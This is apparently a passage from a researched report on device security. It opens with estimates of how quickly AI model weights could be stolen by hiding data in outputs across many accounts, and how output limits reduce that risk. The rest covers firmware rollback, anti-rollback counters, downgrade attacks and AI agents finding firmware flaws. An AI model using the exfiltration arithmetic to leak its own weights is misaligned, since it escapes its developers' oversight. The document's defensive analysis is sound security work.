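where M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 28.8 trillion bits, and ten pages of text per account per day, or 240,000 bits, of which a tenth can hide data. With one account and no compression, the theft would take over three million years. With 200,000 accounts it would take 6,000 days, and compressing the weights to a thirty-second of their size reduces that to 188. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed weights would be out in less than four days.

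A faster theft is also less likely to be caught. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability 0.999^T, which is about 0.25% for 6,000 days and 83% for 188 days. These estimates somewhat favour the attacker because they leave out any added risk of detection from running more accounts, as well as the computing power needed to compress the weights on the developer's own servers. The thirty-two-fold compression is also slightly stronger than the strongest that Brown and colleagues tested on the exam, which lowered the small model's score by eight points.

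Some of RAND's experts called output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Their usefulness depends on how much the model has to send out. A 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry ten pages of text a day to each of 360,000 people, more than enough for a company's own researchers. Serving 100 million people at the same rate takes about 278 megabits per second, and an attacker who could use all of that capacity could extract a terabyte in eight hours. Output limits therefore suit an internal research model much better than a popular public service.

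Developers can lower the connection's data limit further by sending less. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending only the model's conclusions, without its written reasoning. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its model's answers can set a lower limit and still send all of them. The paper also proposes having the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full text for the user.

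Network limits don't stop a person from carrying data out on a drive. Copying a terabyte to a portable drive takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, and the draft standard relies on drives for large transfers between enclaves. Encryption protects the data if a drive is lost or stolen in transit, but not from an insider who has the key. Know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of the techniques behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

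## How a device returns to earlier firmware

A device can return to earlier firmware only if a working copy still exists and something can load it. Many devices keep that copy in a spare storage area and can undo a failed update within minutes, with nobody present. Others rely on a recovery image or wait for a technician with a laptop. These methods work well when an update fails to start, but less well when an intruder damages the firmware on purpose or when an update starts normally and misbehaves a day later.

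### One update through A/B slots

A/B slots are two storage areas for firmware, one running and one spare. Suppose the pump controller runs version 7 from slot A when the manufacturer releases version 8. The controller also has a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a device that stops responding. It counts down from a set time, and working firmware resets it before it reaches zero. The update then goes as follows:

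1. Version 7 marks slot A as confirmed and slot B as unusable, then writes version 8 into slot B. The pumps keep running.
2. Version 7 reads slot B back and checks the hash and the manufacturer's signature. If either check fails, the update ends and slot A stays in use.
3. Version 7 marks slot B as unconfirmed, sets its retry counter to 3, makes it the next slot to start and restarts the controller.
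4. The bootloader reads slot B's mark and counter. If the slot is unconfirmed and the counter is above zero, the bootloader subtracts one, switches on the watchdog and starts version 8. If the counter is at zero, it marks slot B as unusable and starts version 7 from slot A.
5. Version 8 runs a health check and keeps resetting the watchdog. If version 8 crashes or hangs, the watchdog restarts the controller, which goes back to step 4. If the health check fails, version 8 restarts the controller itself, with the same result.
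6. If the health check succeeds, version 8 marks slot B as confirmed, and the bootloader starts it from then on.

If version 8 hangs every time, the counter falls from 3 to 0 over three attempts, and the fourth restart brings back version 7. With a 60-second watchdog, this takes a little over three minutes. The bootloader has to lower the counter before it starts version 8, because firmware that crashes immediately could not lower it, and the controller would restart forever.

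If a background routine resets the watchdog at fixed intervals, the controller can stop controlling the pumps and still appear healthy. The firmware should therefore reset the watchdog only after completing a full cycle of reading the sensors and setting the pumps.

### The Android and MCUboot designs

Android phones use nearly this procedure. The retry counter usually starts at 3, according to the Android Open Source Project. If neither slot will start, the bootloader should load a recovery image or show an error message. The bootloader must never mark a slot as successful; Android itself does that. This makes sense because the bootloader can't detect what happens after it hands over control.

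After the restart, a small program checks the new system for corrupted data and then marks the slot as successful. According to the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*, this check runs before most services start, because they could make irreversible changes that would prevent a safe return. A slot counts as successful if it can start, run and update itself. At the beginning of an update, Android marks the running slot as successful even if its user interface keeps crashing, because the phone can still receive a repair. A pump controller needs a stricter standard, because it might be able to update itself but not read the tank level.

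MCUboot is an open-source bootloader for microcontrollers, the small chips that run many embedded devices. According to MCUboot's *Bootloader*, it normally starts firmware only from the primary slot. To try new firmware, it swaps the contents of the primary and secondary slots piece by piece, recording its progress so that it can finish the swap after a power cut. The new firmware must then mark itself as good before the next restart, or MCUboot swaps the previous firmware back.

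This design has no retry counter, so a brief power cut during the trial returns the controller to version 7 even if version 8 has no fault. That wastes an update but leaves a working device. A version that hangs is a bigger problem because MCUboot cannot act until the next restart, so an unattended device needs the watchdog to restart it.

MCUboot checks a new image before swapping it in and erases it if the check fails. If it finds the image in the primary slot invalid, it halts, because that image may be compromised. Checking the primary slot at every start is optional. The check takes one or two seconds on a slow chip, so designers can have MCUboot reuse an earlier result, but then it won't detect later tampering with the stored firmware. Designers can also have MCUboot overwrite the old version during an update. Overwriting is simpler than swapping, but the device can't return to the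 old version afterward.

Swapping also wears out flash memory, which survives a limited number of erasures. In the documentation's example, the memory withstands 10,000 erasures, the firmware takes up 150 KB, and each piece passes through a 4 KB scratch area. One update erases the scratch area about 37 times, so the device can install about 267 updates. A 16 KB scratch area raises the number to 1,067. A failed trial counts as two updates because the device has to swap the old firmware back in. Since 267 updates are enough for monthly updates for about 22 years, wear is mainly a concern for developers who load new firmware many times a day.

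### What a second copy costs

The table compares three ways of returning a device with 64 MB of firmware to a working state. It assumes a 16 MB recovery image, and the times are rough estimates.

| Method | Storage | Time out of service | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B slots | 128 MB | One restart, or a few minutes if every trial fails | Something damages both slots, or the health check accepts a bad version |
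| Single slot with a recovery image | 80 MB, plus space for the download | The whole installation, usually minutes | Power fails during writing, and the recovery image cannot obtain a new copy |
| Restoration by a technician | 64 MB | Hours or days | Nobody has the right file, tool or password, or many devices fail at once |

A recovery image can be a small program that cannot run the pumps but can install firmware that does. On phones without A/B slots, the recovery image reads the new system from another part of storage and writes it over the old one. The device has to store the download until it is installed, and an uncompressed 64 MB file would bring the total to 144 MB, more than A/B slots need. A single slot therefore saves storage only if the file is much smaller than the firmware, the device writes the file into the slot as it arrives, or the device has spare space anyway.

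A single slot also carries more risk. The Android Open Source Project's *Frequently asked questions* says that a failed installation on a single-slot phone usually left it unusable. It also reports that in May 2017, 95% of owners of Google's Pixel phones, which had A/B slots, were running the latest security update after a month, compared with 87% of owners of the older Nexus phones. Owners of newer phones may differ in other ways, so the slots might not explain the whole gap.

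A device can add a second slot without doubling its system storage. The 2016 Pixel needed 5,000 MB for its system areas with A/B slots, 7% more than the 4,680 MB needed by a single-slot version that Google tested. According to the Android Open Source Project, the engineers kept the increase small by halving the main system image and removing the separate recovery and cache areas.

Newer Android phones store only compressed changes during an update, rather than a full second copy of the system, and merge those changes into the main copy after a successful start. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Virtual A/B overview*, an update to a typical Pixel system needs 6.6 GB in total with this method, compared with 9 GB with two full slots and 5.9 GB with a single slot. The phone can undo an update that fails to start, but once it has merged the changes, it no longer holds the old version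 and can't return to it if a fault appears a week later.

#### Adding a 4 GB model

An AI model greatly increases the storage needed. An industrial computer might have 64 MB of firmware and a 4 GB language model that answers technicians' questions. If the designers treat the model as part of the firmware, A/B slots take up 2 × (64 + 4,000) = 8,128 MB. If they duplicate only the firmware, the total is 2 × 64 + 4,000 = 4,128 MB, about half as much. The device then has no spare model, so a failed model update leaves technicians without answers, but the firmware still works. Keeping a 500 MB older model as a fallback would bring the total to 4,628 MB.

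Versioning the firmware and the model separately also shortens updates. Over a connection of 1 megabit a second, a 64 MB firmware fix downloads in about nine minutes, whereas the firmware and a 4 GB model together take about nine hours. If the model has its own signature and loads later, the device can also start without waiting the 20 seconds it takes to check the model at 200 MB a second. The owner can also undo a bad firmware update without losing an improvement to the model.

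Some combinations of firmware and AI model versions won't work, such as version 7 of the firmware with a model built for version 8. MCUboot can handle several firmware images that have their own slots, and each image can carry a signed list of the other versions it needs. If rolling back one image would break another, MCUboot can roll back both. The same arrangement could work for an AI model, as long as a compatible older model is still on the device. If the device keeps only one copy of the model, new models have to work with both the current and the previous firmware.

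### Keeping the recovery image out of reach

A/B slots protect mainly against accidents. Version 7 needs write access to slot B to install updates, so an intruder who takes full control of version 7 could destroy slot B and then slot A.

In 2018 NIST published Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which also covers deliberate damage. It sets out three functions:

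- Protection prevents unauthorised changes to firmware and important data, for example by rejecting an update without a valid signature.
- Detection finds unauthorised changes before the device runs the altered firmware.
- Recovery restores the firmware and data after an attack or other corruption.

A device can have some of these functions without the others. AMI, a firmware company, says the publication calls a platform "protected" if it meets the guidelines on protection, even if it can't fully repair itself. A "recoverable" platform can detect corruption and repair it, and a "resilient" one meets all the guidelines. A pump controller that rejects unsigned updates but has no recovery image could qualify only as "protected". If its firmware were corrupted, the controller would stay out of service until a technician arrived.

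Recovery depends on a copy of the firmware that the attack has not altered. *4.3 Mutable Code/Data Recovery*, in the chip maker Microchip's documentation, describes a recovery image stored separately from the main firmware. *4.3.1 Assets* adds that the image needs protection from modification. If the running system could write to the image, malware could destroy both copies, or add itself to the recovery image so that every recovery reinstalled it.

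Designers can put the recovery image in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, or the bootloader can lock the memory that holds the image until the next restart, before it starts the main firmware. An intruder who takes over the running system then cannot change the image. The bootloader and the public key it uses need the same protection, because someone who could change them could make the device accept any firmware.

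Locking the recovery image also blocks ordinary updates, so an image from the factory could contain years of known flaws by the time anyone needs it. It should therefore do very little. On the pump controller, it could accept signed firmware over a local cable and keep the modem off until a current version is running.

Microchip's documentation says only authorised people should be able to start this kind of recovery. It also says recovery can destroy evidence, since the corrupted firmware may show how the attack worked. An owner who expects to investigate should copy the damaged memory before overwriting it, if the equipment can stay out of service that long.

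### Attacks that disabled devices

In December 2015, attackers who cut power in parts of Ukraine also overwrote the firmware of converters that linked substation equipment to control rooms. Staff could no longer operate the affected substations remotely, and crews had to restore power by hand on site.

Attackers struck the European KA-SAT network of Viasat, a satellite internet company, on 24 February 2022. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that they entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the network used to manage customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in the modems' flash memory. The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The security research blog Reversemode (2022) compared the memory of an attacked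 modem with that of a working one and found a clear pattern of destruction.

The attackers may not have damaged the modems' firmware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Viasat* reports that the company had no evidence of compromised firmware and said a factory reset could fully restore the modems. iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack* reports that Viasat and a supplier nevertheless shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because this was the fastest way to get customers back online. A modem cannot download a repair while it is offline. A repairable device may therefore still need replacing if its owner has no quick way to repair it.

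The evidence of damaged firmware is much clearer for Poland, where attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, reports in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the attackers logged in to the Hitachi controllers at most of these sites through a default account. They then uploaded firmware in which they had replaced the first instructions with 240 meaningless bytes. Each controller crashed as soon as it tried to run this firmware, restarted and crashed again. Network operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

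The controllers could have rejected the file if they had checked its signature. Only one of the four firmware versions in use at the farms supported this check, and nobody had switched it on. The check also had a flaw that could let an attacker bypass it, and the manufacturer fixed this flaw in a later version.

A/B slots might have saved these controllers, because a retry counter can easily handle firmware that crashes at its first instruction. The attackers could have uploaded the file again, but a normal update writes only to the spare slot, so each attempt would have interrupted service for a few minutes. Slots would have been much less useful on another make of controller at some of the farms. The attackers logged in to those controllers with full administrator rights and ran a command to delete every file, which could have erased the files in both slots.

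The attackers also disrupted a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that, according to the plant's staff, the attackers stopped its Siemens controllers and set passwords that blocked changes. Operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, which kept the outage short. No customer lost heat or electricity. But the reset deleted the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them. The attackers were also still active in the plant's network more than two and a half hours after the operators began this work, so they might have been able to undo it.

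Another controller could not recover. The attackers had used it to enter the plant's network, and before leaving they corrupted its partition table, which lists where each part of the device's storage begins. Staff tried a factory reset, but it did not repair the table, so the controller still would not start. A recovery image could have helped only if the bootloader could find it without that table.

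### What older firmware does not restore

Returning to version 7 replaces the program but not necessarily the data it uses. If version 8 converted the controller's stored settings to a new format, version 7 might not be able to read them. It could then fall back on factory defaults and start the second pump at the wrong tank level. Version 8 can avoid this by converting a copy and keeping the original until well after the update.

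Changed settings can also disable a device whose firmware is intact. At the Polish sites, the attackers changed the passwords of network converters and set their addresses to 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so nothing else could reach them. Restoring older firmware would not have fixed this if it left the existing settings in place. The owners needed a backup of the correct settings and a way to reset the devices on site.

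Many attached parts have their own firmware, such as the pump controller's modem and the drive that sets the motor's speed. If version 8 also updated the modem, going back to version 7 leaves the new modem firmware in place, and the two may not work together. The 2016 Pixel kept two copies of its radio firmware, so the radio could return to its earlier version with the rest of the phone. If a part has room for only one copy, the manufacturer can update it separately, after the main firmware has proved reliable.

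Restoring firmware does not make stolen keys secret again. The restored controller will use the same key to identify itself to the control room, so an intruder who copied that key can still impersonate the controller. The utility has to replace keys and passwords before it reconnects the controller. If the manufacturer's private signing key was stolen, every device that accepts its signatures needs a new public key.

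Physical damage also remains after a rollback. A pump that ran dry because of false readings may have a worn seal or an overheated motor, and version 7 will run it as if it were undamaged. Someone should inspect the equipment before putting it back into service.

### Faults that a start-up check misses

Version 8 starts normally despite its once-a-day sensor fault, so a check that tests only startup will confirm it within a minute, after which the device can no longer return to the earlier version automatically. A longer trial is more likely to reveal the fault. If a fault occurs at random, on average once every T hours, the chance that it appears during a trial of t hours is 1 − e^(−t/T). With T = 24, that chance is 0.7% for a ten-minute trial, 63% for a one-day trial and 95% for a three-day trial.

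The health check also has to detect the fault. A false reading of two metres looks normal if the tank often holds two metres of water. The firmware could compare changes in the reading with the flow in and out. If 30 cubic metres more water enters than leaves a tank with a floor area of 60 square metres, the level should rise by half a metre. A very different change in the reading suggests a fault.

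Some functions run so rarely that even a long trial may not trigger them. For example, the cutoff that stops a pump before it runs dry might not be needed for months. The health check can test the cutoff by supplying a simulated low reading, with the real pump disconnected from the test, and confirming that the firmware sends a stop command. The fault-detecting model needs a similar test because it may load correctly and still miss worn bearings. The check could replay recordings of known faults and count how many the model detects.

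Longer and stricter checks have drawbacks. Under MCUboot's single-trial design, any power cut during a three-day trial would undo a good update. A check that requires contact with the manufacturer's server would fail during every network outage, and a permanently disconnected controller could never pass it. The trial also runs on real equipment, so a fault can flood the building before the check detects it.

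Some faults take longer to appear than any practical trial lasts. For example, a 32-bit millisecond counter overflows after 49.7 days, and badly written firmware may fail when it does. Manufacturers can release an update to a few devices first and watch for such faults, but the utility still needs a way to trigger a rollback manually. A manual rollback works only if version 7 is still available and the controller's anti-rollback counter still allows it.

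## Why devices refuse older firmware

The pump controller may refuse to start version 7 even if its spare slot holds an intact copy. Many manufacturers add a check that rejects old firmware, because a bootloader that accepts any validly signed version will also accept those with known flaws. The same check can leave an owner with no firmware that starts, as Google warned Pixel 10 owners in May 2026.

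### Old signatures stay valid

A downgrade attack works because a signature does not expire when the manufacturer finds a flaw. RS-Key's *Anti-rollback*, part of the documentation for a hardware security key, says that "every image you signed stays valid forever". Each security fix therefore leaves another old version that an attacker could use.

Products with long lives accumulate many validly signed firmware versions. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), which covers the security chips in cars, gives vehicle lifetimes of more than 10 to 15 years. A car that receives four updates a year for 15 years will have 60 such versions, and an attacker can choose the one with the vulnerability that is easiest to exploit.

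*Downgrade Attack on TrustZone* (2017) describes phones that accepted older signed versions of the software in their protected area, which handles secrets such as encryption keys. When told of the problem, some makers replied that a fix would take too many resources, especially for older phones, that an attacker would also need another vulnerability, and that some owners want to go back to older software. Samsung supported a fix from the Galaxy S8 onwards.

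### Windows Downdate

Installing an older version of firmware or an operating system can bring back its security flaws. The best-documented recent case involves Windows. In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security firm SafeBreach, presented Windows Downdate, a tool that took over the Windows Update process to install old versions of important system files. According to SafeBreach's *Downgrade Attacks Using Windows Updates*, this exposed a fully patched computer to thousands of flaws that Microsoft had already fixed.

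The owner would have had trouble noticing the downgrade. SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024) explains that the computer reported itself as up to date and could not install later updates, while recovery and scanning tools found nothing wrong. The attacker needed administrator rights to use the tool, so it could only deepen an existing intrusion.

Microsoft first responded in August 2024 with a list of outdated files that Windows should refuse to load. The list covered virtualization-based security, a part of Windows that protects secrets even from administrators. Owners had to switch the list on themselves. SecurityWeek's *More Details Shared on Windows Downgrade Attacks After Microsoft Rolls Out Mitigations* reports that Microsoft needed more time for a full patch because blocking so many files could break things. In October, Microsoft patched a related flaw in which an attacker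 could trick an administrator into restoring an earlier state of the system. According to SafeBreach, Microsoft had still not patched the takeover of the update process by an existing administrator that month, because it does not count this as crossing a security boundary.

Once an owner has applied the optional list, the computer's firmware holds a lock that remains after the disk is reformatted. Microsoft's *Guidance for blocking rollback of Virtualization-based Security (VBS) related security updates* (2024) warns that the computer may then fail to start if the owner uninstalls an update, and may restart endlessly without showing an error message. Old recovery disks may also stop working. To undo the lock, the owner has to turn off Secure Boot, the feature that checks signatures when the computer starts.

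In 2025 Microsoft added a milder protection that is on by default. It blocks outdated files while Windows is running but lets the computer start after the owner uninstalls an update. On some newer versions, Windows also ties certain encryption keys to the current protection, so an attacker who rolls everything back can't unlock the data. To allow recovery, Microsoft lets an owner go back one update and keep access to the keys, unless the strict list is in force. Microsoft evidently decided that most owners needed a way to go back, even though an attacker might be able to use it too.

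Real attackers also use old signed files. In 2023, a bootkit (malware that runs before the operating system) called BlackLotus replaced part of Windows' start-up software with a vulnerable older version. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) describes a newer bootkit, which attackers used after gaining administrator access to diplomatic networks in Central Asia. The computers had been patched but not set to reject the old files. Revoking vulnerable versions is a separate step from patching, and owners can easily miss it.

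### AI tools make old firmware easier to study

An attacker who wants to use version 5 has to know what is wrong with it. Manufacturers often say little about the flaws they fix, but an attacker can find them by comparing version 5 with version 6. This used to take an expert, since firmware normally comes without its source code. *CyberBinGym* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can do it. Each agent gets a flawed program and its patched version, with no source code or description of the flaw, and has to work out an attack. The paper warns that agents able to do this could greatly reduce the expertise and time needed to develop an attack from a released patch.

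In *Cracking Firmware with Claude*, the security firm Bishop Fox describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an encrypted firmware image for a SonicWall network appliance and unencrypted files from a different version of the same product. The model used those files to find the key and decrypt the image, which a senior researcher at the firm had previously done by hand. Bishop Fox says that a job that takes a senior researcher several days took only a few sessions of light supervision with the model.

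The result has limits, most of which the firm states. Its staff knew the encryption could be broken, and they redirected the model when it got stuck. Decrypting firmware also only makes it possible to study the code, and does not reveal a flaw. But the experiment shows how useful files from another firmware version can be to an attacker, and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer among the strongest models.

Two other firms used AI to find the flaws themselves. Binarly (2026) reports that an AI-guided search rediscovered a firmware vulnerability that people had already found manually. Nozomi Networks' *Firmware Archaeology Toolset* (2026) presents an AI-assisted method that started with encrypted firmware and led to a way to run code on a device remotely, with no action by its user. These firms sell security products or services and have reason to publish their successes. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*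 (2026) gives a more cautious account. The AI agents it describes reported a Bluetooth encryption flaw that turned out to be a false alarm, and people had to buy and operate radio equipment to check other findings.

False alarms are less of a problem for an attacker than for a manufacturer, because the attacker needs only one real flaw and can test suspected flaws on a device bought for the purpose. The time between a security update and a working attack on the previous version will probably keep shrinking. A device that can still start the previous version is therefore at risk sooner than it used to be.

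### The anti-rollback counter

To refuse old firmware, a device needs a record of how old is too old. The manufacturer puts a security number in each firmware image, and the device keeps an anti-rollback counter. After verifying the signature, the bootloader compares the two:

- If the image's security number is below the counter, the bootloader refuses the image.
- If the numbers are equal, the image starts.
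- If the image's number is higher, the image starts, and the device raises the counter to match, either immediately or later.

The image's signature has to cover the security number. Otherwise, an attacker could change the number in version 5 and leave the rest alone. The bootloader also has to compare the numbers every time the device starts. If it checked only during updates, an attacker could skip the update procedure and write version 5 straight into storage.

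The security number is separate from the release number and rises only when a release fixes a security flaw. Ban explains in *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* that this lets owners still move between versions that share a number. If version 8 fixes a flaw in the remote login, the pump controller's releases might look like this:

| Release | What changed | Security number |
|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | Contains a serious flaw | 1 |
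| Version 6 | Fixes the flaw | 2 |
| Version 7 | Adds a new pump schedule | 2 |
| Version 8 | Closes a hole in the remote login | 3 |

With the counter at 2, the utility can switch freely between versions 6, 7 and 8, but nobody can install version 5. Once the counter is at 3, only version 8 will start. If version 8 had contained no security fix, its number would have stayed at 2, and the utility could return to version 7 at any time.

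The counter must survive power cuts and must never go down, even when it reaches its maximum. Many chips achieve this with fuses, tiny elements that the chip can burn once and never restore. The counter's value is the number of burned fuses, so 48 fuses can count only to 48. Ordinary binary counting would take 48 bits past 281 trillion, but it requires some bits to change from one back to zero (as when 01 becomes 10), which a fuse can't do.

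Some devices keep the counter in a protected area of flash memory instead, which allows far more steps but is less secure against someone with physical access to the device. *Keyless Entry* (2025) cites researchers who turned back such a counter on an Android device. PSA Certified also mentions keeping the record in the cloud, but doubts this is practical for most products. A disconnected pump controller could not use a cloud record.

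Some devices don't need a separate counter. Ban explains that if the running firmware is stored in memory inside the chip and the bootloader trusts it, the bootloader can compare a new image with the installed one. This fails if an intruder takes over the running firmware, or if the firmware is in a separate memory chip that someone could rewrite directly. A controller in a lightly guarded pumping station should therefore have fuses.

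### How long the fuses last

Nobody can replace a burned fuse, so the manufacturer has to make the supply of fuses last as long as the product. RS-Key runs on the RP2350, a small chip with 48 steps, while Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* describes a chip with 255. The table shows how long each supply lasts.

| How often the counter rises | 48 steps | 255 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 4 years | 21 years |
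| Every three months | 12 years | 64 years |
| Twice a year | 24 years | 127 years |

A manufacturer that raised the security number with every monthly release would use up 48 steps in four years, long before most pump controllers or cars wear out. Over a 15-year life, 48 steps allow about three increases a year. That should be enough if the manufacturer raises the number only for flaws that an attacker could exploit by installing older firmware. RS-Key recommends this and notes that a single later increase blocks all earlier versions just as well as an increase at each release. Until that increase, an attacker can still use the earlier versions.

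The device keeps working when the fuses run out. It still accepts new firmware numbered 48, but every later release has the same number, so the device can no longer use the counter to distinguish older releases from newer ones. A flaw in one of these releases remains available to anyone who can reinstall that release.

Changing the signing key is a second defence. The manufacturer signs the repaired firmware with a new key, confirms that it starts, and then has the device permanently refuse to start anything signed with the old key. The RP2350 has room for four keys, so this works about three times. But the owner has to leave key slots empty, and someone with physical access might be able to put their own key in one. RS-Key's standard setup closes the spare slots, which rules out later key changes. That is a reasonable choice for a device that will probably never need 48 steps.

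An attacker who can raise the counter could make a device inoperable. If an intruder burned all 48 fuses on the pump controller, the controller would refuse all existing firmware until the manufacturer signed a version with the number 48. *Firmware Rollback Protections*, part of a collection of embedded-device threats and defences from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, warns of this risk and advises designers to consider carefully whether rollback protection suits their product. PSA Certified, by contrast, strongly recommends rollback protection at its lowest certification level and requires it at the two higher ones.

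### When to raise the counter

MITRE compares two ways of raising the counter after an update. In the automatic method, the device raises it as soon as the new firmware has passed the signature and integrity checks and loaded. From then on, neither an attacker nor the owner can go back to the old version. If the pump controller raises its counter to 3 when version 8 first loads, version 7 will no longer start when the utility discovers the sensor fault the next day.

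Automatic raising can also stop A/B slots from working as a fallback. If version 8 loads correctly but then keeps crashing, the bootloader will try version 7 and now have to refuse it. Ban therefore accepts early raising only for devices that overwrite the old version during an update, since they have nothing to return to.

In the other method, the device can start either version until a management service sends it a secure message. The service sends this message once the new version has shown no faults. As calculated earlier, a three-day trial has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs about once a day, so the utility would probably find the sensor problem while it could still return to the older version.

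During those three days, an intruder can go back to version 7 too. Even if its login hole had already existed for a year, those days would be riskier than average, because attackers can use the release of version 8 to work out where the hole is, and AI tools are making that search faster. The wait is easiest to justify on a disconnected controller, where few attackers could reach the login.

The message is another weak point. MITRE points out that an attacker who blocks it could stop a device from ever accepting the new firmware and beginning operations. If the device instead runs the new firmware while it waits, blocking the message leaves the old version usable indefinitely. A disconnected controller will receive the message only if a technician brings it. The designers could have the controller raise the counter by itself after, say, 14 days of running normally.

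### The Pixel 10's unusable spare slot

Google's May 2026 update raised the anti-rollback version on the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold. These phones can no longer start earlier builds of Android 16, according to the warning reproduced in 9to5Google's *Pixel 10’s May 2026 update prevents you from installing older Android versions* (2026). Droid Life's *Google Issues Warning for May 2026 Pixel 10 Update* (2026) reported that Google added special instructions to its download page on 5 May.

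The instructions, in Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices*, describe how a phone can lose its fallback:

1. The phone installs the May update in one slot and starts it successfully. The other slot still holds an earlier build with an older bootloader.
2. The owner manually installs another build over the May version, and that build fails to start.
3. The phone falls back to the other slot.
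4. The bootloader there is below the new minimum, and the phone ends up in what Google calls "an unbootable state".

Google tells owners who install builds manually to install the full May update again after the phone has started successfully with it once. Both slots then contain a bootloader that the phone accepts.

Most owners will never run into this problem. An ordinary update goes into the spare slot, so the next one replaces the old bootloader there and leaves the May version as the fallback. 9to5Google expects trouble mainly for developers, who often install builds by hand. But Google had published the same instructions a year earlier for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 series, so it knew about the problem and still left owners to fix it themselves.

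### Ways to keep a way back

A device could avoid part of this conflict by raising the counter only after the new firmware has run and passed its health check. Ban recommends this for any device that can revert, though the counter may not rise until after a second restart. The controller could then return to its old firmware if the new version crashed at once. This would not have helped the Pixel owner, whose May update had already started successfully, and it does nothing about a fault that appears after the trial run.

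To avoid the Pixel problem, the controller should update the spare slot before raising the counter. After version 8 passes its trial in slot B, the controller would copy it to slot A and then raise the counter to 3. If one copy becomes corrupted, the other will start. However, the copies contain the same mistakes, so a sensor fault that turns up in the second week affects both.

The controller could instead keep two different versions and never let the counter exceed the lower of their security numbers. With version 7 in one slot and version 8 in the other, the counter would stay at 2. When version 9 replaced version 7, both slots would hold firmware with a security number of at least 3, so the counter could rise to 3 and the controller could still fall back from version 9 to version 8. However, version 7 and its login hole would remain available for longer, about six months if the manufacturer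 releases firmware twice a year.

A manufacturer can also make an exception for one device by signing a permission for it, which would be one way to apply PSA Certified's principle that rollback should need authorisation. The utility reports the sensor fault, and the manufacturer signs a short file that allows the controller with that serial number to run version 7. The bootloader checks the permission along with the firmware. A technician can carry the file to a disconnected station, and it works only on that controller.

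Such a permission needs to expire. Burned fuses can't be restored, so the permission has to override the counter each time the controller starts, and an intruder who found the file a year later could use it to bring version 7 back. The manufacturer could prevent this by making the permission valid only while the counter stands at 3, so that it would stop working once a later version raised the counter to 4. The login hole would still be open while version 7 ran, and the manufacturer's staff would have to verify that the person asking for the permission was the owner.

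The safest option is to add the new security fix to the old code and release it under a higher number. The manufacturer could add the login repair to version 7, give it the security number 3 and call it version 7.1. The utility would get correct sensor readings with the hole closed, and bootloaders would accept the update under their normal rules. MITRE notes that vendors can always return to old firmware by repackaging it with a new version number. If they did this without including the fix, however, they would be carrying out a downgrade attack on their own customers.

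After an update stopped Pixel owners from going back from Android 13 to Android 12, Google released special Android 12 builds for developers, according to Android Central's *Google might say no more to Android rollbacks on the Pixel 10*. These builds lacked the latest security patches, and Google did not intend them for everyday use.

Rebuilding takes time because the manufacturer has to test version 7.1 like any other release. It also requires that the manufacturer still exists and supports the product. For the pump controller, it would be sensible to raise the counter after a trial of several days, keep a bootable version in each slot, and use a signed permission until version 7.1 is ready. The utility should keep the controller off the network while the permission is in use.

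### Who decides what a device may run?

All of these remedies except the first two leave the decision with the manufacturer, and many owners object to that. Android Central argues that a quick return to last month's version solves the problem when a new version causes trouble. PhoneArena's *Google may put another annoying limitation on Pixel 10 users* describes the change as part of a gradual loss of freedom on Android. OnePlus drew complaints in early 2026 after reports that going back to older software would make some of its phones unusable. According to Centrum.cz, the restrictions also affect people who replace Google's software with alternatives such as GrapheneOS, and some Pixel 10 Pro owners could not install an older version of GrapheneOS after the update.

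Repairers have a related complaint. A technician might replace a broken pump controller with one whose counter the factory has already set to 3, then find that it refuses version 7, which the utility has tested with its pumps. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, nobody can sign a version 7.1 or a permission. 9to5Google asks Google to give the public, or at least developers, tools for recovering phones that get stuck. The request is reasonable, because a recovery tool that installs only current firmware would not help an attacker install an older version.

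Manufacturers could also abuse the security number. Nothing technical stops a company from raising it for a release that removes a feature or blocks other firms' spare parts, and the owner could not undo the change. Publishing the security reason for each increase would make such abuse easier to spot.

The security argument for refusing older firmware is that a device can't tell its owner from anyone else holding it. If a phone's owner can install an old version with a known hole, so can a thief. A computer can't distinguish an intruder with administrator rights from a real administrator, which is why the Windows Downdate attack worked. Owners also don't bear all the risk. If someone downgrades a water utility's controller, customers could lose their water.

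This reply is a strong argument against a button that lets anyone restore older firmware, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer has to hold the key. With RS-Key, the owner holds it, signs the firmware and sets the minimum version on each device. A thief can't sign anything, but the owner can rebuild old code when necessary. The owner also has to guard the signing key and track which releases fix serious security holes. A large utility could probably manage this, but most phone owners could not. Another compromise is to leave the choice to whoever sets up the device. *Anti-Rollback Protection*, part of the documentation for a Linux-based system for embedded devices, describes a counter check that is off by default.

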